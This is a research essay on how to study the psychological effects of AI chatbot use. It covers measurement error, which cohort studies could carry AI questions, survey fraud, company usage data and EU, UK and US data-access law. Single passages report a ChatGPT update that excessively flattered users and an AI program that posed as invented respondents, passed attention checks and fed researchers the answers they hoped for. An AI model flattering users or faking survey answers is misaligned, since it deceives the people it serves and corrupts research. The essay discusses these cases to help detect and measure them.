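In 2021, Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared people's reports of their digital media use with logs from their devices, and found a correlation of about 0.38. If the same is true of AI use, a true correlation of 0.10 between use and depression would appear in a survey as about 0.038.

The sample size needed to detect a correlation is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the correlation squared. With perfect measurement, a study would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 at the 5% significance level. To detect a correlation of 0.038, it would need about 5,400, or about seven times as many (1 ÷ 0.38² ≈ 6.9). A panel of 800 people with excellent records of their AI use could therefore be as informative as a survey that asked more than 5,000 people to report their own use.

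The factor of seven is only a rough guide. Parry and colleagues studied digital media in general, and people may remember their chatbot use better or worse than their time on Instagram. The calculation also assumes that logs measure use perfectly, which logs of AI use plainly don't. If logs correlated at 0.8 with true use, and their errors were unrelated to the errors in people's reports, the reports would correlate with true use at 0.38 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.48. The survey would then need a little over four times as many people.

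Systematic errors are worse than random ones because a larger sample doesn't reduce them. If depressed people tend to overestimate how long they spend with chatbots, a survey can show a correlation between use and depression where none exists. A survey of 50,000 people would show the same false correlation, and the researchers would be more confident in it.

The most economical design is probably to ask everyone the survey questions and collect logs or donated chats from a random subset, with extra effort to persuade people who are reluctant. The subset shows how accurate the survey reports are, and whether depressed people misjudge their use more than others do. Researchers can then correct the results for the whole sample. For example, if they observe a correlation of 0.038 and the reports' validity is 0.38, they can divide the correlation by the validity to recover 0.10. But they must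 also divide the margin of error by 0.38. In a survey of 5,400 people, a margin of about 0.027 either way becomes 0.07, so the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.17.

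## Choosing the studies that will carry the questions

Adding these questions to a study that was already running before ChatGPT costs little compared with starting a new one, and the older study already has the early scores. For most purposes, then, researchers need to find an existing study that can serve as a host. A good host would have:

- at least one wave before November 2022, and preferably several
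- the same outcome measures in the waves since
- room for questions about AI within the next year or two
- participants' permission to link their answers to health, school or other records
- attrition low enough, and well enough understood, to correct for
- money for several more waves

Researchers can negotiate or pay for most of these, but they can't add an early wave afterwards.

The table compares six candidates. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study follows young Americans, Understanding Society follows British households, and the Health and Retirement Study follows Americans over 50. The Northern Ireland Life and Times Survey polls a new sample of adults each year. The Nordic countries keep registers of their whole populations. The HEALthy Brain and Child Development (HBCD) Study follows American children from before birth.

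| Study | Data from before late 2022 | Repeated outcomes | Room for AI questions | Links to records | Attrition | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | Five to seven yearly visits | Mood, diagnoses, supervised cognitive tests | New protocol due in 2027 | Medical records planned | 5% lost, but up to 41% have missed a visit | Up to $223 million for 2027–31, not guaranteed |
| Understanding Society | Yearly since 2009 | Distress, life satisfaction | Innovation Panel takes proposals | Yes, with consent | Substantial | Public, in multi-year rounds |
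| Health and Retirement Study | Every two years since 1992 | Memory, depression, loneliness | Short experimental modules | Medicare and Social Security, with consent | Moderate, plus deaths | Public, in multi-year rounds |
| Northern Ireland Life and Times | Yearly since 1998 | Some, as topics rotate | Had an AI module in 2025 | Not designed for it | None, as samples are new | Depends on sponsors |
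| Nordic registers | Decades | Diagnoses, prescriptions, school results | Only through an added survey | Built in | Almost none | Secure |
| HBCD | None, but the children are too young to have used chatbots | Early development | Still adding visits | Possible | Too early to judge | Public |

### ABCD has the baseline but not the AI question

ABCD researchers at 21 sites enrolled nearly 12,000 children aged 9 and 10 between 2016 and 2018. They see the children every year and scan their brains every second year. The ABCD Study's *ABCD Youth Protocol Summary* (2023) shows that the five-year visit included a timed mental arithmetic test and a psychiatric interview. When ChatGPT came out, the last children to join had reached about their four-year visit, and the first had reached about their six-year visit.

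The slow enrolment is useful because it spread the five-year visits from about late 2021 to late 2023. Some participants took the tests at 14 or 15 before ChatGPT existed, and others took them at the same age afterwards. Researchers can compare the two groups without mistaking the effects of age for those of AI, although the later group had also had longer to recover from the pandemic.

ABCD lacks a record of who used AI. ABCD Study's *Novel Technologies* sets out the screen-use questions that young people answered from the first visit to the seven-year follow-up. They cover streaming, games, texting, social media, video chat, browsing and schoolwork, but none mentions AI. A girl who spent her evenings talking to a character on Character.AI might have counted that time as texting, as browsing, or only in her total screen time. The questions also changed. Participants first chose from seven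 ranges of time, later gave hours and minutes, and later still answered some items only for weekend days.

Phone records may fill part of the gap. Some participants installed an app that logged their phone use for three weeks. The summary scores group apps by the category their makers chose, so ChatGPT, listed under productivity, is grouped with calendars and to-do lists. The more detailed files might let researchers pick out ChatGPT itself, but so far only for Android phones, and most American teenagers have iPhones. On iPhones, the app recorded typing through a special keyboard, but the researchers stopped this on 19 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT came out, because participants found the keyboard a burden. Future releases should include app use on iPhones.

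The next chance to add questions to the ABCD Study is close. The current round of data collection runs to March 2027, according to VCU, the Virginia university that runs one of the sites. NIH's *Limited Competition for the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development -Extended (ABCD-E) Study*, a funding notice from June 2026, invites the existing teams to follow the participants for another five years, starting in April 2027 at the earliest. The plans include a mobile app for surveys and links to electronic medical records. ABCD Study's *Continuing the Arc of Development Meeting Summary* (2026) reports that, at a planning meeting in July 2025, the co-chair said the teams that win funding would choose the measures. Experts there also suggested letting outside researchers apply for grants to add measures. Anyone who wants an AI module should therefore talk to the existing teams now.

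Young adults at the meeting asked for short surveys on their phones, and one thought five minutes was the longest a survey should take if it had to be answered several times a day. Five questions about AI would fit easily within that limit. They also wanted to know exactly which data an app would collect and how to stop the collection, so a request for their chat histories would need much more care than a questionnaire.

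ABCD has kept 95% of its participants, which is exceptional for a study of this length. But people can miss visits and still count as retained. Just over 7,000 participants, about 59% of those who enrolled, have never missed a visit, and about 10,000 have missed at most two. One anonymous respondent in ABCD Study's *Compiled Responses to Request for Public Comments on ABCD* (2026) writes that lower-income participants have been the hardest to keep. Participants of all incomes will be harder to keep over the next few years, as they leave home for college, work or the military.

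Moving the cognitive tests online would save travel but let people use a chatbot during them. One suggestion from the meeting was to choose at random who takes the tests remotely. If participants choose for themselves, researchers can't tell whether the remote group scored differently because of the setting or because different kinds of people chose it. With random assignment, the gap between the groups measures the effect of the setting, including any help from AI.

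ABCD is also one of the few panels large enough to help study rare outcomes such as psychosis. Nora Volkow, who directs the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, said at the meeting that its planners wanted 10,000 children partly to study cannabis and psychosis. The participants are now entering the years when psychosis most often begins. If some of them develop it after long conversations with a chatbot, researchers will have a decade of earlier interviews and tests to examine. There will still be few cases, however, and because the participants were all born within a few years of one another, ABCD can't show how AI affects children or older adults.

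### Understanding Society and its test panel

Understanding Society interviews adults of all ages. It has included the same 12-question measure of distress, the GHQ-12, every year since 2009, and some participants joined from an older panel and have scores going back to 1991. Adults also took memory and reasoning tests in 2011–13, long before chatbots were widely used, but one early set of scores can't establish a trend.

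Its advantage is that it interviews everyone in a household. If a man starts spending his evenings with a companion chatbot, researchers can check whether his wife becomes lonelier, even if she never uses one. Panels that recruit unrelated individuals can't measure that spillover.

New questions can go first to the Innovation Panel, a smaller sample that Understanding Society uses to test methods. The *Innovation Panel, Waves 1-17, User Guide* (2025) invites proposals for experiments and new questions. In earlier experiments, researchers varied the wording of questions, sent people surveys when a particular event occurred, and asked for consent to link answers to tax records, Twitter and LinkedIn. The panel has needed new members at waves 4, 7, 10, 11 and 14.

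On AI, the guide lists a set of hypothetical scenarios about how people would prepare for automation. These concern jobs, not personal use of chatbots. Before proposing a module on personal use, researchers should check whether the main survey's latest questionnaires already include a question about it, because a second question with slightly different wording could produce two series that aren't directly comparable.

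The Innovation Panel could settle some of the disputes over wording that RAND's two surveys left open. In the same month, a randomly chosen half of the members could answer a question about "generative AI" and the other half one about an "AI chatbot", so any difference beyond chance would come from the wording. In another experiment, researchers could ask people to donate their chats, varying the payment and privacy protections offered, before a larger study commits to one approach.

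### Older adults

The Health and Retirement Study adds younger people every six years to replace those who die or leave, and about 20,000 people take part in a typical wave. With permission, researchers can link participants' answers to Medicare claims. They could then check a sudden fall in memory scores against diagnoses of stroke or dementia before attributing it to chatbot use.

The study's record of AI use is much weaker. The long-running question in the core interview covers only whether people regularly use the internet, so it doesn't separate email from ChatGPT. The study also runs short experimental modules with random subsets of participants, and an AI module could start there. But a module run once couldn't measure change over time, so the study would need to add at least the questions on frequency and purpose to the core interview.

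Each participant also answers the loneliness questions only every four years, although the study runs a wave every two. Since 2006, half the participants have received the questionnaire that includes these questions in one wave and the other half in the next. Someone who answered in 2022 and 2026 could have started using a companion chatbot at any point in between, so the date of first use is especially important.

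### A survey that already asks about AI

ARK's *Northern Ireland Life and Times Survey 2025* (2026) includes a full module on AI. ARK is a research centre run by Northern Ireland's two universities. The module covers whether people have heard of AI, how they use it, whether they have had training, and whether they worry about fairness, personal data and energy use.

The module shows how quickly an established survey can add questions about AI, and how easily those questions can end up serving another purpose. Of its 17 entries, six concern learning about AI and one concerns how people use it. None covers how often they use it or when they started. Repeating the module would show whether attitudes had changed, but not whether frequent users had become more or less trusting. Adding questions on frequency and date of first use would make the next round much more useful for research on psychological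 effects, although different people would still answer each round, so the survey could not track changes in individuals.

### Nordic registers

In Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, every resident has a personal number that appears in records of hospital care, prescriptions, education and income. Researchers with permission can link those records for the whole population, and people leave the data only when they die or emigrate.

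The registers contain no record of chatbot use, so researchers would have to survey a random sample and link the answers to the registers. Because the registers also cover people who refuse to answer, researchers can check whether those people have more psychiatric diagnoses or take more antidepressants, and adjust for it. In an ordinary survey without such records, they have to guess how the missing people differ.

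Denmark has supervised reasoning scores going back to 1957. Young men called up for military assessment have taken largely the same 45-minute test since then, at about the same age. Because the test is supervised, a change in scores after 2022 would not reflect help from a chatbot during the test, although it could reflect many other things. Norway's birth cohort, MoBa, includes about 114,000 children born between 1999 and 2009, and ABCD's experts list it among the studies whose measures could be made to match ABCD's.

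### Children who have not started

For young children, researchers can still recruit before exposure. HBCD has seven visits, from pregnancy to between 16 and 32 months of age, and according to HBCD Study's *Study Instruments* (2025), the data released so far come mainly from the first three. These children are too young to confide in a chatbot, but their parents may have asked one about fevers and feeding, so the study should record the parents' use from pregnancy onwards.

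When the HBCD children reach 9, in the early 2030s, researchers could give them the tests that ABCD's children took at the same age in 2016–18. This would allow a comparison with children tested before 2022, but only if somebody preserved the old tests and kept giving them in the same way. In Britain, Generation New Era plans to follow about 30,000 children born in 2026, which could allow similar comparisons.

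In the phone data from Maheux and colleagues, about 20% of children aged 10 to 12 used generative AI apps, roughly twice the share at 8 and 9. A new cohort study that recruited children at 7 could measure them once or twice before most of them started using these apps. ABCD recruited children at 9 or 10, which was early enough to measure them before they used cannabis and most social media, but starting at that age now would be too late to measure some children before they first used a chatbot.

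### Who is missing

Nearly all these candidates are in rich countries, but some studies elsewhere have early waves. The Longitudinal Ageing Study in India interviewed more than 70,000 people, mostly aged 45 or over, in 2017–19. Young Lives has followed 12,000 children in Ethiopia, India, Peru and Vietnam since 2002. Adding questions about AI to those studies could be more useful than adding another module in Britain, because more of the participants can probably still give a baseline. The wording would need testing in each language. Device logs would be hard to interpret because many people share a phone.

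Young children can't fill in questionnaires about their own AI use. *Directory of Public Datasets for Youth Mental Health to Enhance Research* (Min, Jing and colleagues, 2025) lists one US survey that could help, the National Survey of Children's Health, which every year asks parents about children from birth to 17. A parent could report whether a child has a talking toy with AI in it, but may know little about what a 15-year-old says to ChatGPT.

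People with severe mental illness are the group that studies are most likely to miss, and they are among those clinicians worry about most. Household surveys leave out people in hospitals, prisons and hostels. People are unlikely to answer a web survey during a psychotic episode, and ABCD excluded children who had already been diagnosed with schizophrenia. The registers include people with severe mental illness but don't record their AI use. The practical solution is to draw an extra sample from patients' records and have interviewers visit clinics to ask the same AI questions as the main survey.

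### What one large survey can become

In November 2026, 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

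A single wave can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. It also provides no pre-use baseline for the third of respondents who already had AI companions. But if the overall percentages hold among the people interviewed, more than 10,000 had not used AI as a companion and about 5,000 had never asked it for advice. If Gallup has their contact details and permission to return, those people could form a panel with a measurement from before they started. A second wave could show whether the lonelier ones were more likely to take up an AI companion, and whether loneliness then changed among those who did.

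Without that permission, Gallup could still repeat the survey with new people. Researchers would then have two measurements for each of the sixteen countries and could check whether loneliness rose more where companion use had grown more. With so few countries, an election or a recession in one of them could distort the pattern. Both approaches require the questions, age range and sampling method to stay the same. If the next survey covers ages 13 to 25 and redefines "companion", the first will have little value as a baseline.

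### Existing series are at risk

Even a well-suited study can't carry the questions if its funding stops. In 2025 the US government cut many of the staff who run its surveys. In April it dismissed the 17-person team responsible for the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which also measures depression. A contractor does the interviewing, and the 2024 results still came out that summer. The National Center for Education Statistics went from about 100 employees to three. The Department of Education had already cancelled a study of children who entered kindergarten in 2023. That study would have been a good source of data on children too young to have used chatbots much.

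The damage went beyond the United States. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which had covered about 90 low- and middle-income countries since the 1980s, lost their American funding in February 2025. The Gates Foundation later paid for some of the work to continue. The surveys are mainly about health and fertility, but in many countries they are among the few with a proper national sample. Rebuilding the teams that draw and interview those samples would take years.

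ABCD's future looks better, though it isn't certain. At the 2025 meeting, the organisers warned that the next phase might receive less money than the first and asked for designs at low, moderate and full funding. NIH now intends to commit up to $223 million over five years for the sites and two central offices, depending on what Congress appropriates each year. That is just under $4,000 a year for each of the roughly 11,300 people still in the study. The National Institute of Mental Health's budget was $2.3 billion in 2026, 9% less than in 2022 according to NIMH (2026), presumably after inflation.

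Most of the federal youth surveys in the directory by Min and colleagues are cross-sectional, so missing a round leaves a gap in the trend but doesn't lose track of any participants. If the Youth Risk Behavior Survey skipped one round, four years would pass between measurements, during which AI products might change completely. The safest course is to put the same few questions into at least two studies in different countries, funded by different governments. Archives should also keep the questionnaires, sampling instructions and test materials, so that another team could restart a cancelled series without changing it.

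### Answers written by AI

A newer problem with online surveys is that a chatbot may be answering them. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that completes surveys on its own. Its answers stayed consistent with an invented person's age, education and earlier responses, and it could infer what the researchers hoped to find and supply data to match. According to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood called this a potentially existential threat to unsupervised online research.

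*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that the demonstration proves less than this, because a program that can complete a survey when given the link may not be able to join a commercial panel, build up a credible history and escape the company's checks for months. It also points out that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else can test the claim. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for the recruitment website Prolific, and another used to advise it. The distinction is still sound, because showing that fraud is possible does not show how much of it occurs.

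The evidence on whether chatbots are answering online surveys is fairly reassuring for now. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a test of 13 companies that supply survey respondents. A detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them, and around 16% of 400 responses from the other, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor and inconsistent, more like those of older bots than those of modern chatbots, which did better than humans on nearly all the measures. But Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and Westwood notes that outsiders can't check it. The detector caught all 125 surveys that the researchers had completed with AI, though that doesn't show how well it would catch a program designed to avoid it.

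People who get help from a chatbot are harder to spot than bots, because they are real people with real accounts. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often this happens. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 weekly ChatGPT users, then looked for conversations that took place during a study and contributed to an answer. ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.0%. The share did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

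Even so, 68% of these people had done it at least once, which is consistent with the 1% because they had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each. Just 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% admitted to ever using AI on a study. The researchers also asked indirectly, by having people report only how many statements on a list were true of them. Some lists included the statement about AI and others didn't, and the difference in the average count estimates the share of people for whom it is true. This method gave 14%, which is not clearly different from the result of asking directly.

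The 1% estimate could be too low, since three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, and it may not apply to other companies. An error rate near 1% would do little harm to most research. A simulation the paper cites found that if 10% of people used AI, an effect of 0.40 SD would shrink to 0.36.

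Research on the effects of AI is an exception, because assisted answers are not spread evenly. The odds that people used ChatGPT in studies roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in their daily use. Suppose heavy users really score 0.10 SD worse than light users on a reasoning test taken at home. If 5% of the heavy users, and none of the light users, have a chatbot answer for them and score 2 SD higher as a result, the average for heavy users rises by 0.10 SD and the difference disappears.

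Participants may also use AI to answer mood questions. Just over half of the assisted submissions included an opinion, preference or other personal answer that ChatGPT had supplied. Researchers can't count on payment rules to discourage this. In 60 assisted submissions, the instructions had plainly banned AI, yet every participant was paid. Prolific's detector checks only written answers, while half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

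### When to pay for a better sample or a supervised test

Probability samples and in-person testing are both expensive, and they solve different problems. With a probability sample, researchers choose whom to invite, so a fraudster can't sign up under many fake identities, but an invited person can still ask ChatGPT for the answers. Supervised in-person testing prevents that, but it doesn't make volunteers from an online panel representative of the population.

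A probability sample is worth its price when the goal is to measure a level or trend for a whole population, such as the share of adults who are lonely. A volunteer panel that always overstated loneliness by 3 percentage points would still get the trend right. But if the panel gradually attracted more people who spend all day online, and the error grew from 3 points to 5, the data would show a 2-point rise that never happened. A volunteer panel is usually good enough for testing the wording of a question or for an experiment that randomly assigns people to use a chatbot.

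In-person testing is worth paying for when a chatbot could improve the score, which is now true of almost every test of reasoning, reading or memory that people take at home. It also helps with young children and with people too ill to answer online. Few studies can afford to test everyone in person every year. A panel could ask about mood, trust and AI use online and bring in a random subset for supervised cognitive tests. If the whole panel also took matching tests at home, researchers could compare the subset's two sets of scores to see how far home scores had drifted from what people can do unaided.

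Interviewers should spend some of their time on people who stop responding. Add Health, a long-running US study that began with teenagers in the 1990s, sends interviewers to a sample of those who don't answer its web survey. An expert at the ABCD meeting warned that these people differ from those who switch easily to the web. If a study of AI lost everyone who dislikes online forms, it would lose many of the participants who don't use AI.

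## Getting company data without exposing users

A panel study can collect only what its participants remember or hand over. AI companies keep records of what their users typed, including users who would never join a study. They can also record which version of the model answered, who received a new feature first, and which conversations their software flagged as a possible crisis. Researchers can recover some of this through data donation, but only from people who agree to donate, and an exported chat history doesn't normally show the flags or the user's test group.

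The dates of product changes are especially useful. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, then withdrew it within days. An annual survey could not isolate such a short episode. OpenAI could compare people who had received the update with people still waiting for it, if it recorded who was in which group.

### What the companies have published

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed names and other identifying details, and a language model then sorted the messages by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read any of the messages. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for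 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.6 billion messages a day by then, so 1.9% would be roughly 50 million a day.

The sample left out people who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and all deleted conversations. People have more reason to delete a conversation about an affair than one about a pancake recipe, so the share of personal messages in the sample is probably too low. The study also left out people who used ChatGPT without logging in. They had been able to do so since April 2024, but the data set included their messages only from March 2025, so OpenAI's own researchers couldn't study nearly a year of logged-out use.

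The same paper used a second data set that would suit a baseline better. It records the date of first use, the number of messages each day, the country and an age band for every consumer account since November 2022. It doesn't record how people felt, and one person can have several accounts.

OpenAI has also estimated how many users may be in trouble. The shares below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

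| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the post gives neither the size of the sample nor the error rate of the software. Errors matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million are in crisis, and that the software detects 800 of them but also flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 1,800 people, more than half of them wrongly. If engineers then halved the false alarms, the total would fall by more than a quarter, to about 1,300, even if the number of users in crisis had not changed. OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable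 with these. The two sets could still be compared if the company ran the old and new software on the same conversations and published both results.

A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and close to 8% if they were different people each week. OpenAI could work out the actual yearly share from its account histories. None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused a crisis, since many people had suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed.

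Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in June 2025 on about 4.5 million conversations. Its system, Clio, uses a language model to summarise each conversation, then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. About 2.9% of the conversations were what Anthropic called affective, in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers and colleagues reported on 1.5 million conversations and found that about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. They judged the conversations and did not know what users believed afterwards.

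Anthropic's 2.9% is a share of conversations and OpenAI's 1.9% is a share of messages, and the two companies used different definitions, so we can't conclude that Claude's users are more emotional. RAND's researchers analyzed a single set of ChatGPT conversations and got figures that differed by a factor of 23, depending on what they counted as mental health.

Only one of these company studies linked usage records to users' survey answers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It compared "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, with a random group of other voice users. Twenty-five automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, pet names and requests for support.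 In November 2024 a pop-up on the website offered both groups an 11-question survey, and 4,076 people answered.

Most of the roughly 6,000 power users whose conversations were mainly in English hardly ever set off the classifiers. The top tenth set them off regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also set them off more often, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real. When Phang and colleagues followed individuals over time, the rate mostly held steady or fell, but it rose for a small group.

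But only about 400 people had both a completed survey and enough English conversations for this comparison. If a tenth of them were the emotionally intense users, that group had only about 40 people. The survey asked how people saw ChatGPT and did not include a standard measure of depression or loneliness. It also appeared only on the website, although the voice feature was at first available only on phones. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the information to tell whether a person's growing attachment came from the model or from events in their life. A cohort study with years of earlier interviews would have much of that information.

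### When a company studies its own product

Six of the seven people who wrote the ChatGPT usage paper had OpenAI affiliations. OpenAI announced the study in *How people are using ChatGPT*, where it wrote that widening adoption supported its belief that access to AI should be treated as "a basic right". Message counts neither support nor undermine that belief. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that Tom Cunningham, the paper's second author, had left OpenAI after warning colleagues of a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company.

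The numbers may still be right. A company intent on hiding bad news would be unlikely to disclose that over a million of its users a week might be planning suicide. But the company disclosed this in a post whose headline result was that a new model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable responses, by the company's own definitions. When clinicians judged whether particular responses were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

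The more serious worry is that companies may never publish some results. According to court filings made public in November 2025, Meta stopped a 2020 research project after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta said the study's method was flawed. That may be true, but outsiders couldn't judge because Meta hadn't published the study.

Some checks on a company's findings are easy to arrange. Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share, and released 100,000 classified messages from it, so anyone can see how the classifiers sort messages. Outsiders still can't check the sample of private messages. A company could let an outside statistician draw that sample and rerun the analysis. It could also register its questions in advance and promise to publish whatever it finds. Researchers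 with donated chats can check whether they see the same trends.

### What European law now allows

The European Union's Digital Services Act limits companies' freedom to refuse to share data. Article 40 gives outside researchers a way to get internal data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

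On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes it as a hybrid service because it answers prompts and can search the web while doing so. According to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026), OpenAI did not contest that description. The extra duties that come with designation apply from January 2027, so as of December 2026 researchers cannot yet use the designation to obtain ChatGPT data.

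To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Their project must help identify or understand a "systemic risk" in the EU, or assess what the company does about one. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list serious harm to mental well-being as one such risk. A team studying whether chatbots relieve loneliness would presumably have to present its work as a study of whether they worsen it, although the same data would answer both questions.

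The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the company is established. For ChatGPT that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which takes the decision in either case.
2. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can extend this if it gives reasons.
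3. If it approves, it sends the company a formal request that fixes the date and conditions of access. It may require the researchers to work inside a secure facility.
4. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or confidential information. Commercial interests are not an automatic ground for refusal, though they can lead to stricter conditions.
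5. If the two still disagree, the company can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part.

A team that applied in the first week of January 2027 could wait until late April for the decision alone.

Researchers may request a broad range of data. The regulation's examples include individual users' histories of what they saw and did, the data used to personalise what they see, logs of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. The test results could be the most valuable, because each test is an experiment the company has already run. But Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* requires a request to be limited in scope and necessary for the research, so no researcher will get a copy of everything.

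The law may not cover ordinary conversation. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation is based on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, and that much ChatGPT use involves no search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If OpenAI disputes that, a request for data on late-night conversations about loneliness could fail even if a request for data on searches for antidepressants succeeded.

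The threshold of 45 million monthly EU users excludes smaller services, however intensely people use them. Character.AI reported about 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, too few to meet it. Article 40 would also not cover a companion app with 2 million devoted users, even though it might matter more for emotional dependence than a search engine with 100 million.

Researchers with a legal right to data don't always get it. Article 40 also covers publicly visible platform data, such as public posts, and by October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that X, TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access even to that. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for that failure. Access to internal data looks more promising. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the vetted route to study whether Google's AI Overviews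 take readers away from news sites.

### Britain and the United States

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers. The act itself gives researchers no access to data, and the regulations have to set out who qualifies, what they may see and who pays. The regulations can cover only services that fall under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom, the UK regulator, has said that a chatbot counts as a search service if it searches more than one website. This raises much the same doubt about private conversation as in the EU.

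No US federal law gives researchers a right to data from AI companies. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first proposed in 2021, would have created one for social media, but Congress has never passed it. The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to answer questions, and in September 2025 it ordered seven, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure their chatbots' effects on children. The answers go to the commission, which decides what to publish.

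California's law on companion chatbots will produce one modest public data series. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count will rise if more users are in crisis, but also if the software gets better at detecting them or shows a helpline number more readily. New Jersey's hospital records had the same problem, and Corredor-Waldron and Currie could correct for it only because they knew when the coding rules had changed. California's series would be much more useful if operators also had to report each change to their detection software.

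### When Facebook shared data voluntarily

American researchers therefore depend mostly on companies' goodwill. The most ambitious voluntary effort in social media was Social Science One, a partnership through which Facebook gave academics data on how its users viewed and shared web links. Facebook made the main release in 2020. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published for the public. Facebook then admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leaning it could not determine.

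Facebook said this was a technical error, which is plausible. But people with no detectable politics surely differ from others in what they read and share, so any study of the US data could have been wrong. Researchers had worked with the files for more than a year without noticing the problem, and Giglietto caught it only because he had a second source to compare them with. An AI company that shares data should therefore also publish simple totals, such as the number of users by country, age band and month, so that researchers can check the detailed files against them.

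### Why removing names is not enough

In 2006 AOL released the search queries of about 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. Conversations with AI reveal far more than searches do. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that a user may disclose their occupation, health concerns, location, political leanings and emotions in a single session. Software can delete names and phone numbers, but if a user mentions that she is the only female vet in a small town and is going through IVF, people there could still identify her.

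Chats also contain private information about people other than the user. A woman who asks how to help her brother through rehab discloses his medical history without his consent. Researchers may also have a duty to act on what they read in children's messages, such as a 14-year-old's report of being hit at home, but they can't do so without finding out who the child is. If only software processes the messages, the child's privacy is safer, but nobody in the study will know that the child needs help.

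People can also misuse data without identifying anyone. On 24 January 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a group had used data from the ABCD Study and other studies to promote claims about race differences. According to the ABCD Study, the people named in the article had submitted misleading information in their request to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had broken the conditions of use. The data contained no names, addresses or birthdays, and the study maintains that there was no breach of confidentiality, but rather improper sharing, access and analysis.

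NIH withdrew the investigator's access and moved the data to a new platform with stricter rules. Applicants must now complete training in responsible use, work at an approved institution and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. Their institution's computers must also meet a federal security standard, as ABCD Study's *Data Sharing* explains. NIH planned to let researchers at universities that can't meet the standard analyse the data on its platform without downloading it, but postponed the launch from spring to autumn 2026 for a security review. Until then, the new rules also exclude some honest researchers at those universities.

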